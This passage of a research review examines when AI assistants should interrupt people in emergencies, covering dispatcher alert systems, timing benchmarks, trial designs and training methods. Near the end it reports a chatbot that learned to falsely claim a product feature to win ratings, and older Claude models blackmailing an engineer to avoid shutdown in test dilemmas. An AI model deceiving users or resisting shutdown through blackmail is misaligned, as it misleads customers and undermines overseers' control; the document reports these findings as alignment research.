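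An earlier survey from Carbyne, a company that sells technology to emergency centres, gives more detail on how centres use AI. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports that, among centres that already had AI, one in four used it for real-time transcription and 19% for translation, while 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. EMS1 reports that only 4% of centres used automated tools to screen calls, although 86% of respondents were at least somewhat comfortable with AI assisting in call-taking. Carbyne has a commercial interest in a high figure for comfort.

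Most of these uses do not involve giving advice. A transcript or translation gives the dispatcher information but leaves the judgement to them. Errors can still do harm, but these uses do not raise the question of when to interrupt.

In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software looks for keywords in live emergency calls and alerts a supervisor, who can then monitor the call. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, describes the system but gives no results. Alerting a supervisor avoids interrupting the dispatcher and lets a second person check whether the warning is right before anyone acts on it. However, the supervisor has to catch up with a call that is already under way, which in a cardiac arrest could use up the 20 seconds the software might have gained.

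### Seattle's undisclosed prompts

A newspaper investigation revealed the best-documented case of live AI prompts in an American emergency centre. Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that software from the Danish company Corti analyses all medical calls to the Seattle Fire Department. The department first used the software to check the quality of completed calls, then in December 2023 began using it to prompt dispatchers during live calls.

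The prompts are for minor illness, not cardiac arrest. When the software identifies a caller whose problem seems minor, it prompts the dispatcher to transfer the call to a nurse line in Texas. The nurses can give advice, arrange a video consultation or order an ambulance. Dispatchers make the final decision, and the department says it does not penalise them for ignoring a prompt.

Dispatchers' behaviour does seem to have changed. The department says that transfers to the nurse line rose by 32%, although a Corti news release had put the rise at 50%. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped that the prompts would also make dispatchers more consistent, because some used the nurse line much more than others, but this did not happen. Perhaps only the dispatchers who already liked the nurse line followed the prompts, but there are no published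 figures for individual dispatchers.

Seattle did not assign its prompts at random, so something else could have raised the number of transfers, and we can't conclude that Seattle succeeded where Copenhagen failed. The department also had no figures on whether callers were better or worse off. Sayre nevertheless told a symposium in 2025 that the system had been validated and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. The rise in transfers shows at most that dispatchers follow the prompts, not how many of the transferred callers needed an ambulance.

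Following a false alarm in Copenhagen would have sent an ambulance to someone who did not need such an urgent response, whereas following a wrong prompt in Seattle can delay an ambulance for someone who does. Ambulances that Seattle's nurses order are exempt from the city's time standards, and the city does not track how long callers wait for them. In 2022, Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than ten hours after a transfer to the nurse line and was later found dead in her apartment. Her case shows what a wrong prompt could lead to, but it happened before the live prompts were introduced, so it is evidence about the risk of the nurse line and not about the AI.

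The public dispute has been mostly about disclosure. The department did not tell callers about the software, and it used the prompts for more than two years without a public review. It argues that a trained dispatcher decides every call. *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (Beekman) reports that the fire chief repeated this to the city council, and that one council member welcomed the approach. The argument is weaker if the prompts caused even part of the 32% rise, because they would then influence who gets an ambulance promptly, even if a dispatcher makes the final decision.

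The chief also said the software takes account of a caller's pace and tone as well as words. That could be a problem for callers who sound calm when seriously ill, or whose speech the software misinterprets. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that a 2019 memo warned of possible bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and that the department did not address it before the live prompts began. Experts have called for the department to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation.

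Seattle has been more open about a newer Corti product. The City of Seattle's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a pilot in which ambulance crews use an app to transcribe what patients say. Crews tell patients about the app before starting it, and patients can decline. This difference in openness is hard to justify by risk, because the prompts affect whether an ambulance comes straight away, while the app only helps with paperwork and a crew member checks its text. Asking a caller's permission during an emergency would waste time, but the city could explain the prompting system on its website and publish how well it works.

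### Accuracy and action

The benefit of a warning depends on how many problems the AI finds that the person would have missed, and on how often the warning changes what the person does:

*gain = m·u*

In Copenhagen, dispatchers who saw no alert missed 9.5% of flagged arrests (*m*). The gain from alerts was 2.6 percentage points, so an alert changed the outcome in about 27% of the arrests that would otherwise have been missed (*u*). The whole gain could be due to chance. If it is real, a model that found twice as many missed arrests would add another 2.6 points at the same *u*, while getting dispatchers to act on every true alert from the existing model would add 6.9 points.

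Dispatchers' compliance depends partly on the prompts' accuracy, because people follow a source more readily when it is right in the cases where they disagree with it. Pressing dispatchers to comply also makes them respond to more false alarms. In Copenhagen, that would have sent some ambulances out unnecessarily. In Seattle, greater compliance would help callers only if the prompts are mostly right, which is still unknown. The University of Washington is evaluating the Seattle system, and the most useful figure it could report would be the number of callers who needed an ambulance after a dispatcher followed a prompt to transfer them.

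## How well do current models judge when to speak, and how should that be tested?

The Copenhagen software alerted a dispatcher whenever its estimate passed a fixed threshold. An assistant built on a general-purpose language model may have no such threshold, in which case the model has to judge when to speak. Several benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) from 2026 measure that judgement, but none involves a user under acute stress.

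### The PITCH benchmark

*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PITCH, the most careful of these tests, which is built from 35 unscripted group chats. Groups of two to four people typed to each other for 15 to 25 minutes, either about a research question or to plan a trip or event. Afterwards they wrote 384 messages that an AI could usefully have contributed, such as how often trains run between Boston and New York. For each message, group members then marked the best turn in the chat and the range of acceptable turns, or said that it should not appear at all, giving 1,091 judgements in total.

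The messages are fixed, so a model's score depends only on when it speaks. The researchers also removed phrases that revealed where a message belonged, such as "as you mentioned earlier".

Fifteen models had to choose when to insert a message into a chat under three conditions. In the live condition, the model read the chat one turn at a time and decided after each turn whether to insert the message, and it could not reverse a decision to insert it. In another, it could see five turns ahead. In the easiest, it read the whole chat before choosing.

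| Who chose the moment | Matched someone's ideal turn | Within someone's acceptable range | Within everyone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, seeing the whole chat | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| A random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

The last column covers only the 296 messages for which the group had at least one turn that everyone accepted.

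When the models could see the whole conversation, they nearly always found an acceptable place for a message. When they had to decide live, they inserted 46.4% of messages before anyone's acceptable range had begun and only 1.0% after every range had ended. Seeing five turns ahead helped little, probably because the early messages came on average about 15 turns before the nearest ideal turn.

The lay people were online volunteers who had not taken part in the chats. They also decided live, and 39.7% of their placements were too early. Wang and colleagues conclude that the lay people did better than the models, but the evidence is weak. The paper gives two different sample sizes, 192 and 331 placements, and even with the larger one, the margin of error on the 23.7% is about five percentage points either way.

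The models' scores also varied widely, from 6.2% for gpt-oss-120b to 32.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, which beat the average lay person. When given the whole chat, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, at 64.8%. Nobody appears to have published PITCH results for newer models.

The conversations in PITCH were calm and typed. A person can scroll back to a chat message that came too early, but a nurse can't do that with a spoken warning. PITCH is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would time an emergency warning well. The tendency to speak too soon is more likely to carry over to emergencies, because it also appears in other kinds of tests.

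### Why so many messages come too early

Thirteen of the models produced reasoning that the researchers could read. Another language model classified 4,349 of those models' justifications for speaking. Of these, 92.8% were based only on the message's relevance to the current turn, 7.0% included an argument that this was a good moment, and 0.14%, or about six, included consideration of waiting for a better one.

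The prompt may have encouraged this impatience. Wang and colleagues told the model that it had information that could help the group and asked whether to insert the message now, but they did not suggest comparing now with later. They did not test other prompts, so it is unclear how much a better one would reduce the impatience.

Small errors also add up when a model decides live, because every turn is another chance to speak too soon. If a model wrongly decides to speak at 3% of turns, and these errors are independent, it has a 46% chance of speaking too early within 20 turns. That is about the rate of early messages in PITCH. An assistant that checks a video once a second would make 20 decisions in 20 seconds.

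### What other tests count as correct

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, as personal assistants with access to an invented person's email, calendar and files. Twenty experts judged 8,000 of the models' responses. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 73% of its responses judged acceptable. Depending on the model, responses came too early in 10.5% to 27.8% of cases and too late in 3.8% to 13.8%. The rates of early responses are lower than in PITCH, but the experts judged each response at an isolated moment, so errors could not accumulate.

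The two best models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, took no action in about 30% of cases, while all but one of the others did so in 5% or fewer. The experts thought that between a fifth and a quarter of the top two models' silences were mistakes, but these mistakes hurt their performance less than constant activity hurt the other models'.

*ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark and a method for making models more selective about when to speak. The benchmark contains 3,244 moments from group discussions, about three quarters of them from real GitHub threads and meetings. Half of the moments called for an intervention and half for silence. Speaking counted as correct only if the group had run into a problem, such as a forgotten constraint, and was not already solving it. Several language models proposed the labels, and people reviewed cases where the models disagreed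 or the evidence was unclear.

With the ProACT method, the model first looks for a problem, then either stays silent or writes a short message. GPT-5.4 spoke at 39.3% of the moments labelled for silence when it used this method, and at all of them in an ordinary chat set-up. That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the ordinary set-up simply generated the next reply.

The scoring is a bigger weakness. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 Nano, rated whether each action was appropriate, and its ratings often contradicted the labels. It rated 65.2% of the ordinary set-up's replies as appropriate at moments labelled for silence, and 83.5% of ProACT's silences as appropriate at moments labelled for speaking. Yang and colleagues argue that many of those silences were reasonable because people were already sorting out the problem. If so, either the labels were wrong or the moments had no clear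 answer.

Tests on live video are closer to what an assistant would face in a kitchen or a ward. *InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave systems standing instructions such as "Tell me when the water boils" and scored timing separately from silence. A reply got full marks for timing if it came within a second of the evidence, and none if it came five seconds late. Every early or repeated message lowered the silence score.

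When researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B once a second whether to speak, it scored 77.8 out of 100 for timing and 10.9 for silence. In a video where a light turned green four times, it spoke 104 times, and 95 of those messages were repeats. Its prompt didn't include what it had already said. JoyAI-VL, which has its own mechanism for deciding when to speak, spoke three times in the same video and missed three of the four green lights. It also spoke in 90% of the videos where the target event never happened.

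Volunteers who watched the videos live scored 74.7 for silence. A few AI agents that could use tools to inspect the video did better than the volunteers overall, but each check took about half a minute, longer than the 20-second lead the alerts had in Copenhagen.

Only one of these benchmarks, *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models can warn people of danger. It uses 481 videos that end in an accident and 259 in which nothing goes wrong. A model succeeded if its first warning named the right hazard and came after the danger was visible but at least one second before the accident. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 13 models, with a success rate of 20.0%. It gave at least one warning in time in 93.6% of the accident videos, but its first warning usually came before the danger was visible.

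More sensitive models caught more accidents but raised more false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 gave warnings in 82% of the safe driving videos but only 23% of the safe home and surveillance videos. Zhao and colleagues suggest that dangers at home tend to look unusual, like an infant climbing a cot rail, whereas traffic looks much the same just before a crash as at any other time.

These results probably make current models look somewhat worse than they are. When annotators were unsure when a danger became visible, they chose the later moment, so some "early" warnings may have been reasonable. The models also date from May 2026 or earlier. But even the first warnings that came between the first sign of danger and the accident came a median of only 1.7 seconds before the accident. That is enough time for three words and a quick reaction, but leaves almost none for braking.

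### People disagree about the right moment

In PITCH, everyone in the group chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of the messages, although most tests of timing assume that each message has one correct moment. One participant's choice matched another's 40.6% of the time, even after they had seen each other's answers and could revise their own. If the benchmark had used one person's choices as the answer key, most of the other members' choices would have been marked wrong. Participants agreed much more about which turns were acceptable, and one participant's ideal turn fell within another's acceptable range 76.1% of the time.

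Averaging the turns would not solve this problem. In one group's conversation, a suggestion about snacks was suitable both when food first came up and much later, when the group returned to the topic. If those were turns 10 and 40, the average would be turn 25, when the group might be discussing hotels.

PITCH deals with this by accepting any participant's ideal turn or range. That is fairer, but the target grows as people disagree more, and even a random turn fell within someone's range a quarter of the time. The share of the group that would accept a placement is more informative. On average, 34.5% of the group would accept the models' live placements.

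Other benchmarks hide disagreement. Pei and colleagues had a single expert judge each response, and Yang and colleagues discarded moments that were still too ambiguous after review. Leaving out the hard cases makes scores look more precise, but an assistant in use would still face those cases.

A test for emergencies should also measure the harm from bad timing, because two warnings equally far from the ideal turn can do different amounts of harm. A warning about a syringe pump that comes ten seconds too early interrupts a nurse, while one about a loose breathing tube that comes ten seconds too late leaves a patient short of air. Several clinicians could watch a recording and mark the earliest and latest moments they would accept for each warning. The test could then report how many of them would accept the model's timing and, separately, how much harm its early and late warnings would probably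 do.

### A test for people under stress

Only a live experiment with people can show whether well-timed help is better than badly timed help or none. A model's message changes what happens next in a live conversation, while a recording stays the same whatever the model does.

Researchers could put nurses in a simulated ward, or untrained volunteers in a room with a manikin, and randomly assign each person to one of three arms:

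- **No assistant.** The person handles the emergency alone or with the usual help, such as a dispatcher on the phone.
- **Well-timed help.** The assistant speaks within the range that experts accept, and waits for a breakpoint if the message is not urgent.
- **Badly timed help.** The assistant says the same sentences in the same voice, but in the middle of a step or after the best moment has passed.

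Since the words are identical, any difference in effect between well-timed and badly timed help must come from the timing. Comparing badly timed help with no assistant would show whether it is worse than no help. Some scenarios should contain no emergency, and some of the assistant's warnings should be false, because otherwise an assistant that talks constantly might score well.

A realistic simulation makes the task itself stressful, although giving volunteers the Trier Social Stress Test beforehand would be the simplest way to cause stress. For example, an actor can play a shouting relative while a monitor alarm sounds and a manikin's condition gets worse. Half the volunteers should face a calm version of the same scenario, to show whether timing matters more under stress.

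That comparison would need about 64 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between well-timed and badly timed help. Testing whether the benefit of good timing is half a standard deviation larger under stress would take about 126 people in each of four groups, or just over 500 in all. Simulator studies of emergencies often have fewer than 50 participants.

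| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Action | Sensors or video show whether the person did the right thing. The judges should not know which arm the person was in. |
| Time to act | The clock starts when the emergency does. If it started at the message, an assistant that waited too long would look fast. |
| Errors after an interruption | Judges check the very next step for a skip or a repeat, because the effect is brief. |
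| Felt effort | The person rates it after the scenario, because a question during the task is another interruption. |
| Later willingness to listen | The person returns days later and hears one true warning from the same assistant. |

The return visit adds to the cost of a study, but a single session is too short to reveal alarm fatigue. Someone could also do well in the scenario and still decide never to switch the assistant on again.

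This design does not suit people in emotional crisis, because it would be wrong to induce a suicidal crisis for research. Researchers can use actors to test what a chatbot says to someone who seems suicidal. To test whether the chatbot leaves people enough time to finish speaking, they can ask volunteers to talk to it about a mildly upsetting event.

### Randomising each moment

An ordinary trial assigns each person once, to have the assistant or not. In a micro-randomised trial, the software decides at random whether to intervene at each moment when an intervention might help, then records what happens soon afterwards. One person may provide hundreds of such moments. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

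*effect of speaking = average outcome after moments with a message − average outcome after moments without one*

*Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation* (Vinci, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) used this design with people who were trying to quit. Participants wore sensors on the chest and wrists for two weeks. The software divided each day into six two-hour blocks and picked a random time in each. If the person was available (not driving, for example), it sent either a short exercise or message, or nothing, at random. About half of the time, the person received a questionnaire within minutes that included questions about how anxious, irritable and restless they felt.

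In the final week, negative mood averaged 1.98 on a five-point scale after a message and 2.07 without one. The difference is small and may be due to chance, since it was the only significant result among 27 comparisons. If the messages did nothing and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such result would still be about one in three. The analysis included only the 16 of 38 participants who wore the sensors and did the exercises as intended.

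The trial could not show whether the messages helped at the most stressful moments, because the algorithm for detecting high negative mood was too strict and participants completed only six questionnaires after a detection. *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (2017) describes a way to study such moments by randomising separately in the minutes that a sensor classifies as stressed and in those it does not, so it still depends on a working sensor. The design also allows for an effect that grows as people practise an exercise and then fades as they get used to the reminders.

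One of the two studies in *Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* tested whether the timing of prompts matters. A wearable device prompted people to do a breathing exercise either when their heart rate varied less than expected or at random times. Perceived stress fell after both kinds of prompt, with no clear difference between them. Heart rate variability rose more after the sensor-triggered prompts, but that may be because unusually low readings tend to be followed by higher ones anyway.

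People could also report their own stress. In *Feasibility and preliminary effects of an individually customizable ecological momentary stress management*, 27 students reported stressful events as they happened. The researchers randomised whether the students then did an exercise of 5 to 20 minutes or carried on as usual. Self-reporting avoids the need for a sensor, but someone doing chest compressions can't fill in a form.

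All of this research concerns everyday stress, where a missed prompt does little harm. In a hospital, the same design would suit routine reminders. The software could choose at random whether to play each reminder immediately, as it does now, or hold it until the next breakpoint. Suppose an immediate reminder raises the error rate at the nurse's next step from 3% to 6%. Detecting that would take about 1,500 randomised reminders, which could be reached if 25 nurses each received ten per shift over six shifts. An ordinary trial that used only one reminder per nurse would need about 1,500 nurses. The exact number would depend on how much the nurses differ in their response.

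One message can affect how a person responds to the next. This may have happened in the Copenhagen trial, which randomised alerts rather than dispatchers. Spacing the test moments further apart reduces this effect but leaves fewer of them to study.

### Testing in real emergencies

No single design can answer every question about an assistant.

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
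| Replaying recordings | When the assistant would have spoken, and how often wrongly | How anyone would have reacted |
| Simulation | Whether timing changes actions, errors and effort | Whether the result holds when a life is at stake |
| Micro-randomised trial | The immediate effect of a message, and whether it fades with repetition | Whether people are better off with the assistant in the long run |
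| Ordinary randomised trial | Whether people with the assistant do better than those without it | Which messages or moments made the difference |

Testing an assistant on recorded emergency calls is the safest way to start. Researchers could also run it silently during live calls, but they would then have to decide what to do if it detected a cardiac arrest that the dispatcher had missed.

Researchers should test deliberately mistimed help only in simulations. In a real emergency, a trial could still vary the timing within the range that experts accept. If some paramedics would mention the defibrillator before the first compressions and others a minute later, neither group knows which is better, and a trial can fairly assign either. The trial should not withhold a warning already known to save lives, and the usual dispatcher should stay in charge throughout. An independent board needs the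 power to stop the trial early, as one did in the trial of the near-hard stop on prescriptions.

Consent is a harder problem. The daughter in the kitchen cannot read a consent form while her father is not breathing. She could have agreed to take part when she installed the assistant, but he is the one at risk and may never have heard of the assistant. An ethics committee would have to decide in advance whether the possible benefit justifies including people like him without their agreement, and the researchers should tell the family about the study afterwards.

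Song and colleagues warn that the first-aid and driving tasks in their benchmark could encourage people to rely on systems that are far from reliable. If a company advertised a high score on these tasks, that would become more likely, especially if it left out how often the assistant spoke when nothing was wrong.

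## How could an assistant be trained to time and word its interventions?

Language models may speak too early because of how developers train them. Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When2Speak* that models are ordinarily trained to give the best reply to a prompt, on the assumption that a reply is always wanted. To learn when to speak, an assistant needs signs of when the user needs help, the option to stay silent, and a reward based on whether its messages help people.

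### Signals of the user's state

In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026), 32 people answered general-knowledge questions while software measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal, on two fingers and tracked hesitant mouse movements. When its estimate of mental strain passed a threshold, the software offered to explain any words in the question that the person selected.

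The threshold changed after every question. In the well-timed condition, it dropped sharply if someone got a question wrong without being offered help, and rose sharply if they declined help and answered correctly. In the mistimed condition the adjustments were reversed, and in the random condition they were arbitrary. Everyone answered 20 questions in each condition.

| Average result | Well-timed | Random | Mistimed |
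|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 62% | 55% | 51% |
| Offers of help per 20 questions | 14.0 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| Share of offers accepted | 68% | 44% | 39% |
| Share of needs for help that the software missed | 21% | 43% | 44% |

The differences in correct answers were significant. Liu and colleagues also report a larger improvement, from 41% to 62%, but the 41% comes from a calibration round that everyone did first, so this comparison is not a fair test of timing.

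The experiment does not show that the sensors helped, because all three conditions used the same sensors and differed only in how the threshold changed. The software could also check each answer, whereas an assistant in a kitchen isn't told whether each step was right. People in the well-timed condition accepted about ten explanations, compared with six or seven in the others, so they may have done better partly because they got more help. Some participants started waiting for help, which would be dangerous in an emergency, and were frustrated when it didn't come.

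Typing can also give clues about when to intervene. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that used typing speed, pauses, undo commands and similar signs to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion, before an AI generated it. The filter withheld 768 of 2,190 suggestions (35%). Programmers accepted 34.2% of the rest, up from 18.4% before the filter.

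Filtering alone cannot explain the whole rise. At the old rate, programmers would have accepted about 403 of the 2,190 suggestions, so even if the filter had withheld none of those, acceptance would have risen only to 28%. The nine regular users may have got used to the tool, or they may have paid more attention once there were fewer suggestions. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

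The filter also learned that programmers accepted fewer suggestions when they were using help features and automatic fixes, which are possible signs of difficulty, or when they had recently rejected several suggestions. A similar filter would be dangerous on a ward because it might withhold suggestions just when a nurse was in trouble and dismissing everything.

Typing and clicks leave out much of what helps predict whether someone will accept an assistant's suggestion. In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 21 programmers reviewed recordings of their work and labelled what they had been doing at each moment, such as thinking or checking documentation. With these labels, a model's predictions of whether a programmer would accept a suggestion were correct 83.6% of the time, compared with 61.9% without them. But an assistant can't ask a paramedic for such labels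 during a resuscitation.

### A gate that decides whether to speak

A small, fast model can decide whether to speak, and a larger one can write the words. Chen, Batchelder and colleagues (2025), in *LLAMAPIE*, built an earpiece assistant that whispers one to three words during a conversation, such as a name the wearer has forgotten. At each half-second of silence, a model with 1 billion parameters predicts whether the wearer needs help. If it predicts that they do, a model with 8 billion parameters either writes the message or blocks it.

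In recordings of 100 practice job interviews, the gate flagged a need for help 222 times, and the larger model vetoed all but 101. When the gate had no record of the help already given, it flagged 530, and the larger model cut these to 105. When the share of training examples in which the larger model should stay silent rose from 25% to 50%, the number of messages fell from 101 to 28.

In a live test, 15 people read a passage and then answered questions about it in conversation. They got 37% right without help and 87% with the whispers. They did about as well when they could consult GPT-4o themselves (89%), but took 13.4 seconds to start answering, compared with 4.9 seconds with the whispers. Very short messages can therefore be enough for people who already partly know the answer, but an untrained bystander does not have that knowledge.

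Two other projects support separating the decision to speak from the wording. *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (Umapathi, 2026) describes an assistant that watched practical tasks through a wearable camera and decided every eight seconds whether to speak. When one model produced the decision and the message together, it spoke at only 146 of the 1,058 moments that called for it. When the model produced only a yes or no, its timing score rose from 0.45 to 0.70 out of 1. A model with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with 4 billion. Like the earpiece, the system needed a record of its past decisions, and without one it spoke every time.

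The same thing happened when Nama and colleagues trained models on 16,000 artificial group chats. Models trained only to decide when to speak missed about half of the moments when they should have spoken, while models also trained to write the message missed about three quarters.

A yes-or-no gate also produces a probability, so a hospital could set a high threshold for routine reminders and a low one for warnings about a loose breathing tube without retraining the model.

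Training an assistant to speak up more often can also make it interrupt wrongly more often. In experiments by Nama and colleagues, one model wrongly interrupted at 4% of the moments that called for silence and missed 52% of those that called for speech. Reinforcement learning cut the misses to 19% but raised the wrong interruptions to 23%. About 14% of all moments called for speech, so the model made between three and four extra wrong interruptions for each miss it avoided. If only 1% had called for speech, it would have made about 54 at the same error rates.

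The reward in this training included an extra penalty for wrong interruptions, which should have made the model quieter. Instead, it spoke more often, most likely because half of the examples at this stage called for speech, a much larger share than in the chats as a whole. As with the earpiece, the mix of examples strongly affected how often the model spoke.

### Predicting what silence would do

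Wang and colleagues found that models hardly ever considered waiting for a better moment. One remedy is to treat silence as an action with consequences. Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried this for an AI shop assistant in *See, Foresee, Act*. From a few video frames, their model describes what a customer is doing and probably wants. It then predicts the result of each of five actions: greeting the customer, asking a question, giving information, recommending a product, or "Hold", which means not intervening. For someone comparing products on a display, a recommendation might be premature, while Hold would let them go on comparing but leave their uncertainty unresolved. The model weighs the five predictions and chooses an action.

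| What the model had when choosing | Right choices out of 509 |
|---|---|
| Predictions for all five actions | 63.7% |
| Predictions for every action except Hold | 47.9% |
| No predictions | 45.4% |

When the researchers removed only the prediction for Hold, almost all the benefit disappeared, even though they still listed Hold as an action and told the model in its instructions that it could choose not to intervene.

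The gap may exaggerate the value of the Hold prediction, because having one blank among five could itself have worsened the model's choices. Two older general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better than the full system (69% and 70%), so the predictions may mainly make up for the weaknesses of a small model. The "right" choices came from rules and expert review of mostly synthetic scenes, and the experiment does not show that customers benefited.

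The idea fits emergencies well, because the prediction for Hold describes the expected harm, if any, from waiting. For the nurse with the syringe pump, it might be "In 20 seconds she will probably have finished drawing up this drug, and the pump will still have more than two minutes left." For the loose breathing tube, it would be "In 20 seconds the patient will have gone another 20 seconds without enough air."

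The assistant has to keep updating the prediction while a message waits. *FLUID* (2026) describes an assistant for step-by-step tasks that decides whether to speak, hold or discard each message as the evidence changes. If the user starts talking, the assistant stops mid-sentence, holds its other messages until the user finishes, and drops any about a step that is already over.

### What should training reward?

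Developers could reward an assistant when people accept its messages, when the immediate task goes well, or when people do better over many episodes. In a hypothetical example, nurses on a ward would miss ten dangerous errors a month without help, and developers compare three versions of an assistant.

| What the assistant does | Messages a month | Accepted in month 1 | Errors prevented in month 1 | Errors prevented in 6 months |
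|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminds nurses of what they were about to do anyway | 200 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Warns at the slightest sign of danger | 400 | 10% | 9 | 30 |
| Warns only when danger is likely | 20 | 60% | 6 | 36 |

A reward for acceptance favours the reminders, which prevent no errors. A reward for immediate success favours constant warnings, but the nurses learn to ignore them, so the warnings prevent fewer errors each month. Only a reward for the total number of errors prevented over six months favours the selective assistant.

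Long-run outcomes are harder to use. One ward would have only 60 errors to prevent in six months, too few to reliably distinguish a version that prevents 30 from one that prevents 36. Testing each version would take nearly 400 potential errors, or about six or seven wards for half a year. The total also doesn't show which messages helped. And if nurses stopped checking for themselves, the assistant would have more errors to prevent, so it would seem more useful as the ward came to depend on it. Developers should therefore count the errors that still reach patients and compare them with wards that have no assistant.

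Acceptance is tempting as a reward because software can record it automatically. Mozannar and colleagues started from a better measure, the time a suggestion saves. By their reasoning, a tool should not show a suggestion if the programmer's chance of accepting it is below:

*(time to check it + time spent waiting for it) ÷ (time to write the code unaided − time to edit the suggestion)*

If checking takes 5 seconds, waiting takes 1, writing takes 40 and editing takes 10, the chance of acceptance has to be at least 20%. This is the same kind of rule as *p > c/B*. But the researchers could not predict even the checking time well, so in practice they relied on the chance of acceptance. This works for hiding suggestions that people would almost certainly reject. Mozannar and colleagues found, however, that using acceptance as a reward for choosing between suggestions could favour fragments over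 complete pieces of code.

Training an assistant on users' immediate satisfaction can make its advice worse. *RLHS* (2025) reports that when developers trained a shopping chatbot on users' immediate ratings, the ratings rose while the real value of its advice fell below zero. For example, the chatbot learned to claim falsely that a product had the 8K resolution a customer wanted. Using ratings that accounted for the simulated consequences of the advice reduced the problem. Similarly, a person in emotional crisis could rate a chatbot highly for agreeing with everything they say, yet be no safer the next day.

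*PASK* (2026) gives a formula that can cover both the short and the long run:

*expected return = average of Σ γᵗ·(helpₜ − λ·interruptionₜ)*

The sum runs over every moment *t*. The weight *λ* sets how much the burden of an interruption counts against the help it gives, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later moments count. If *γ* is close to 1, a false alarm today can count against the assistant because it makes next week's warning less effective, but only if training continues long enough to include the loss of trust. The formula ignores this alarm fatigue when *γ* is close to 0.

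A practical compromise would be to train the assistant on immediate outcomes minus a penalty for each message, as Hsu and colleagues did with their simulated pilot, and then use long-run results from real wards to set the size of the penalty.

### Why calm raters may choose the wrong reply

Developers often train chatbots by asking people to compare two replies, then training the model to produce the kind they prefer. A rater at a desk can skim or reread the wordy reply to the daughter in the kitchen, but she has to listen to all of it. The rater may also mark down a shorter reply for leaving out the sympathy, the definition of cardiac arrest or the defibrillator. Ratings by calm people reading transcripts may therefore favour replies that are too long for someone in an emergency. This is an inference from how ratings work and needs a direct test.

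Some indirect evidence suggests that calm users want a different style from people under stress. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, had 16 people write with a proactive assistant for a week. They often ignored its suggestions to avoid breaking their flow, and found them less intrusive when they were not worded as directives. An assistant trained on such preferences might learn to ask "Do you want to do CPR?", the wording that got the least agreement from emergency callers. But calm people don't always like long replies. In the quiz study by Liu and colleagues, seven participants found the explanations too wordy or imprecise, while three liked the extra detail.

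Raters could instead listen to each reply at normal speed while doing chest compressions on a manikin. Training would be better still if it relied less on their opinions and rewarded the wording that gets untrained people to start sooner and press deeper.

### Scripts, principles or both?

Dispatchers' scripts are obvious training examples for wording. Written principles, such as "put the action first" and "never blame the person", could cover emergencies that have no script. It is an open question whether scripts or principles carry over better to unfamiliar emergencies, but Anthropic has studied a similar question in the ethical training of its Claude models.

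In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations that closely resembled the test, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for the AI's choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more of these examples reduced it to about 1%. However, training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit.

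Training the model to give advice generalized better than training it on examples resembling the test. In the advice conversations, the AI helped a user think through an ethical dilemma. With 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations, the model did as well on the test as it had with about 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and it did better in the audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

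In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than using examples alone, and that combining the two works best. They don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and they don't regard them as a substitute for well-designed rewards.

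None of this research tested timing or short sentences, so it applies to emergencies only by analogy. An assistant trained only on cardiac arrest calls might carry the firm tone that suits CPR into emergencies where a wrong instruction could do serious harm. If it had also learned why the tone suits CPR, it would have a reason to be more careful elsewhere.

Developers could copy the advice method by training the model to coach a trainee dispatcher. The model would explain why callers should hear one action at a time and why a hesitant "yes" may mean no. Emergency messages should leave these explanations out. In the successful examples used by Kutasov and colleagues, the AI explained its reasoning to the user, but an assistant in an emergency may have time for only four words, so it shouldn't learn that habit.

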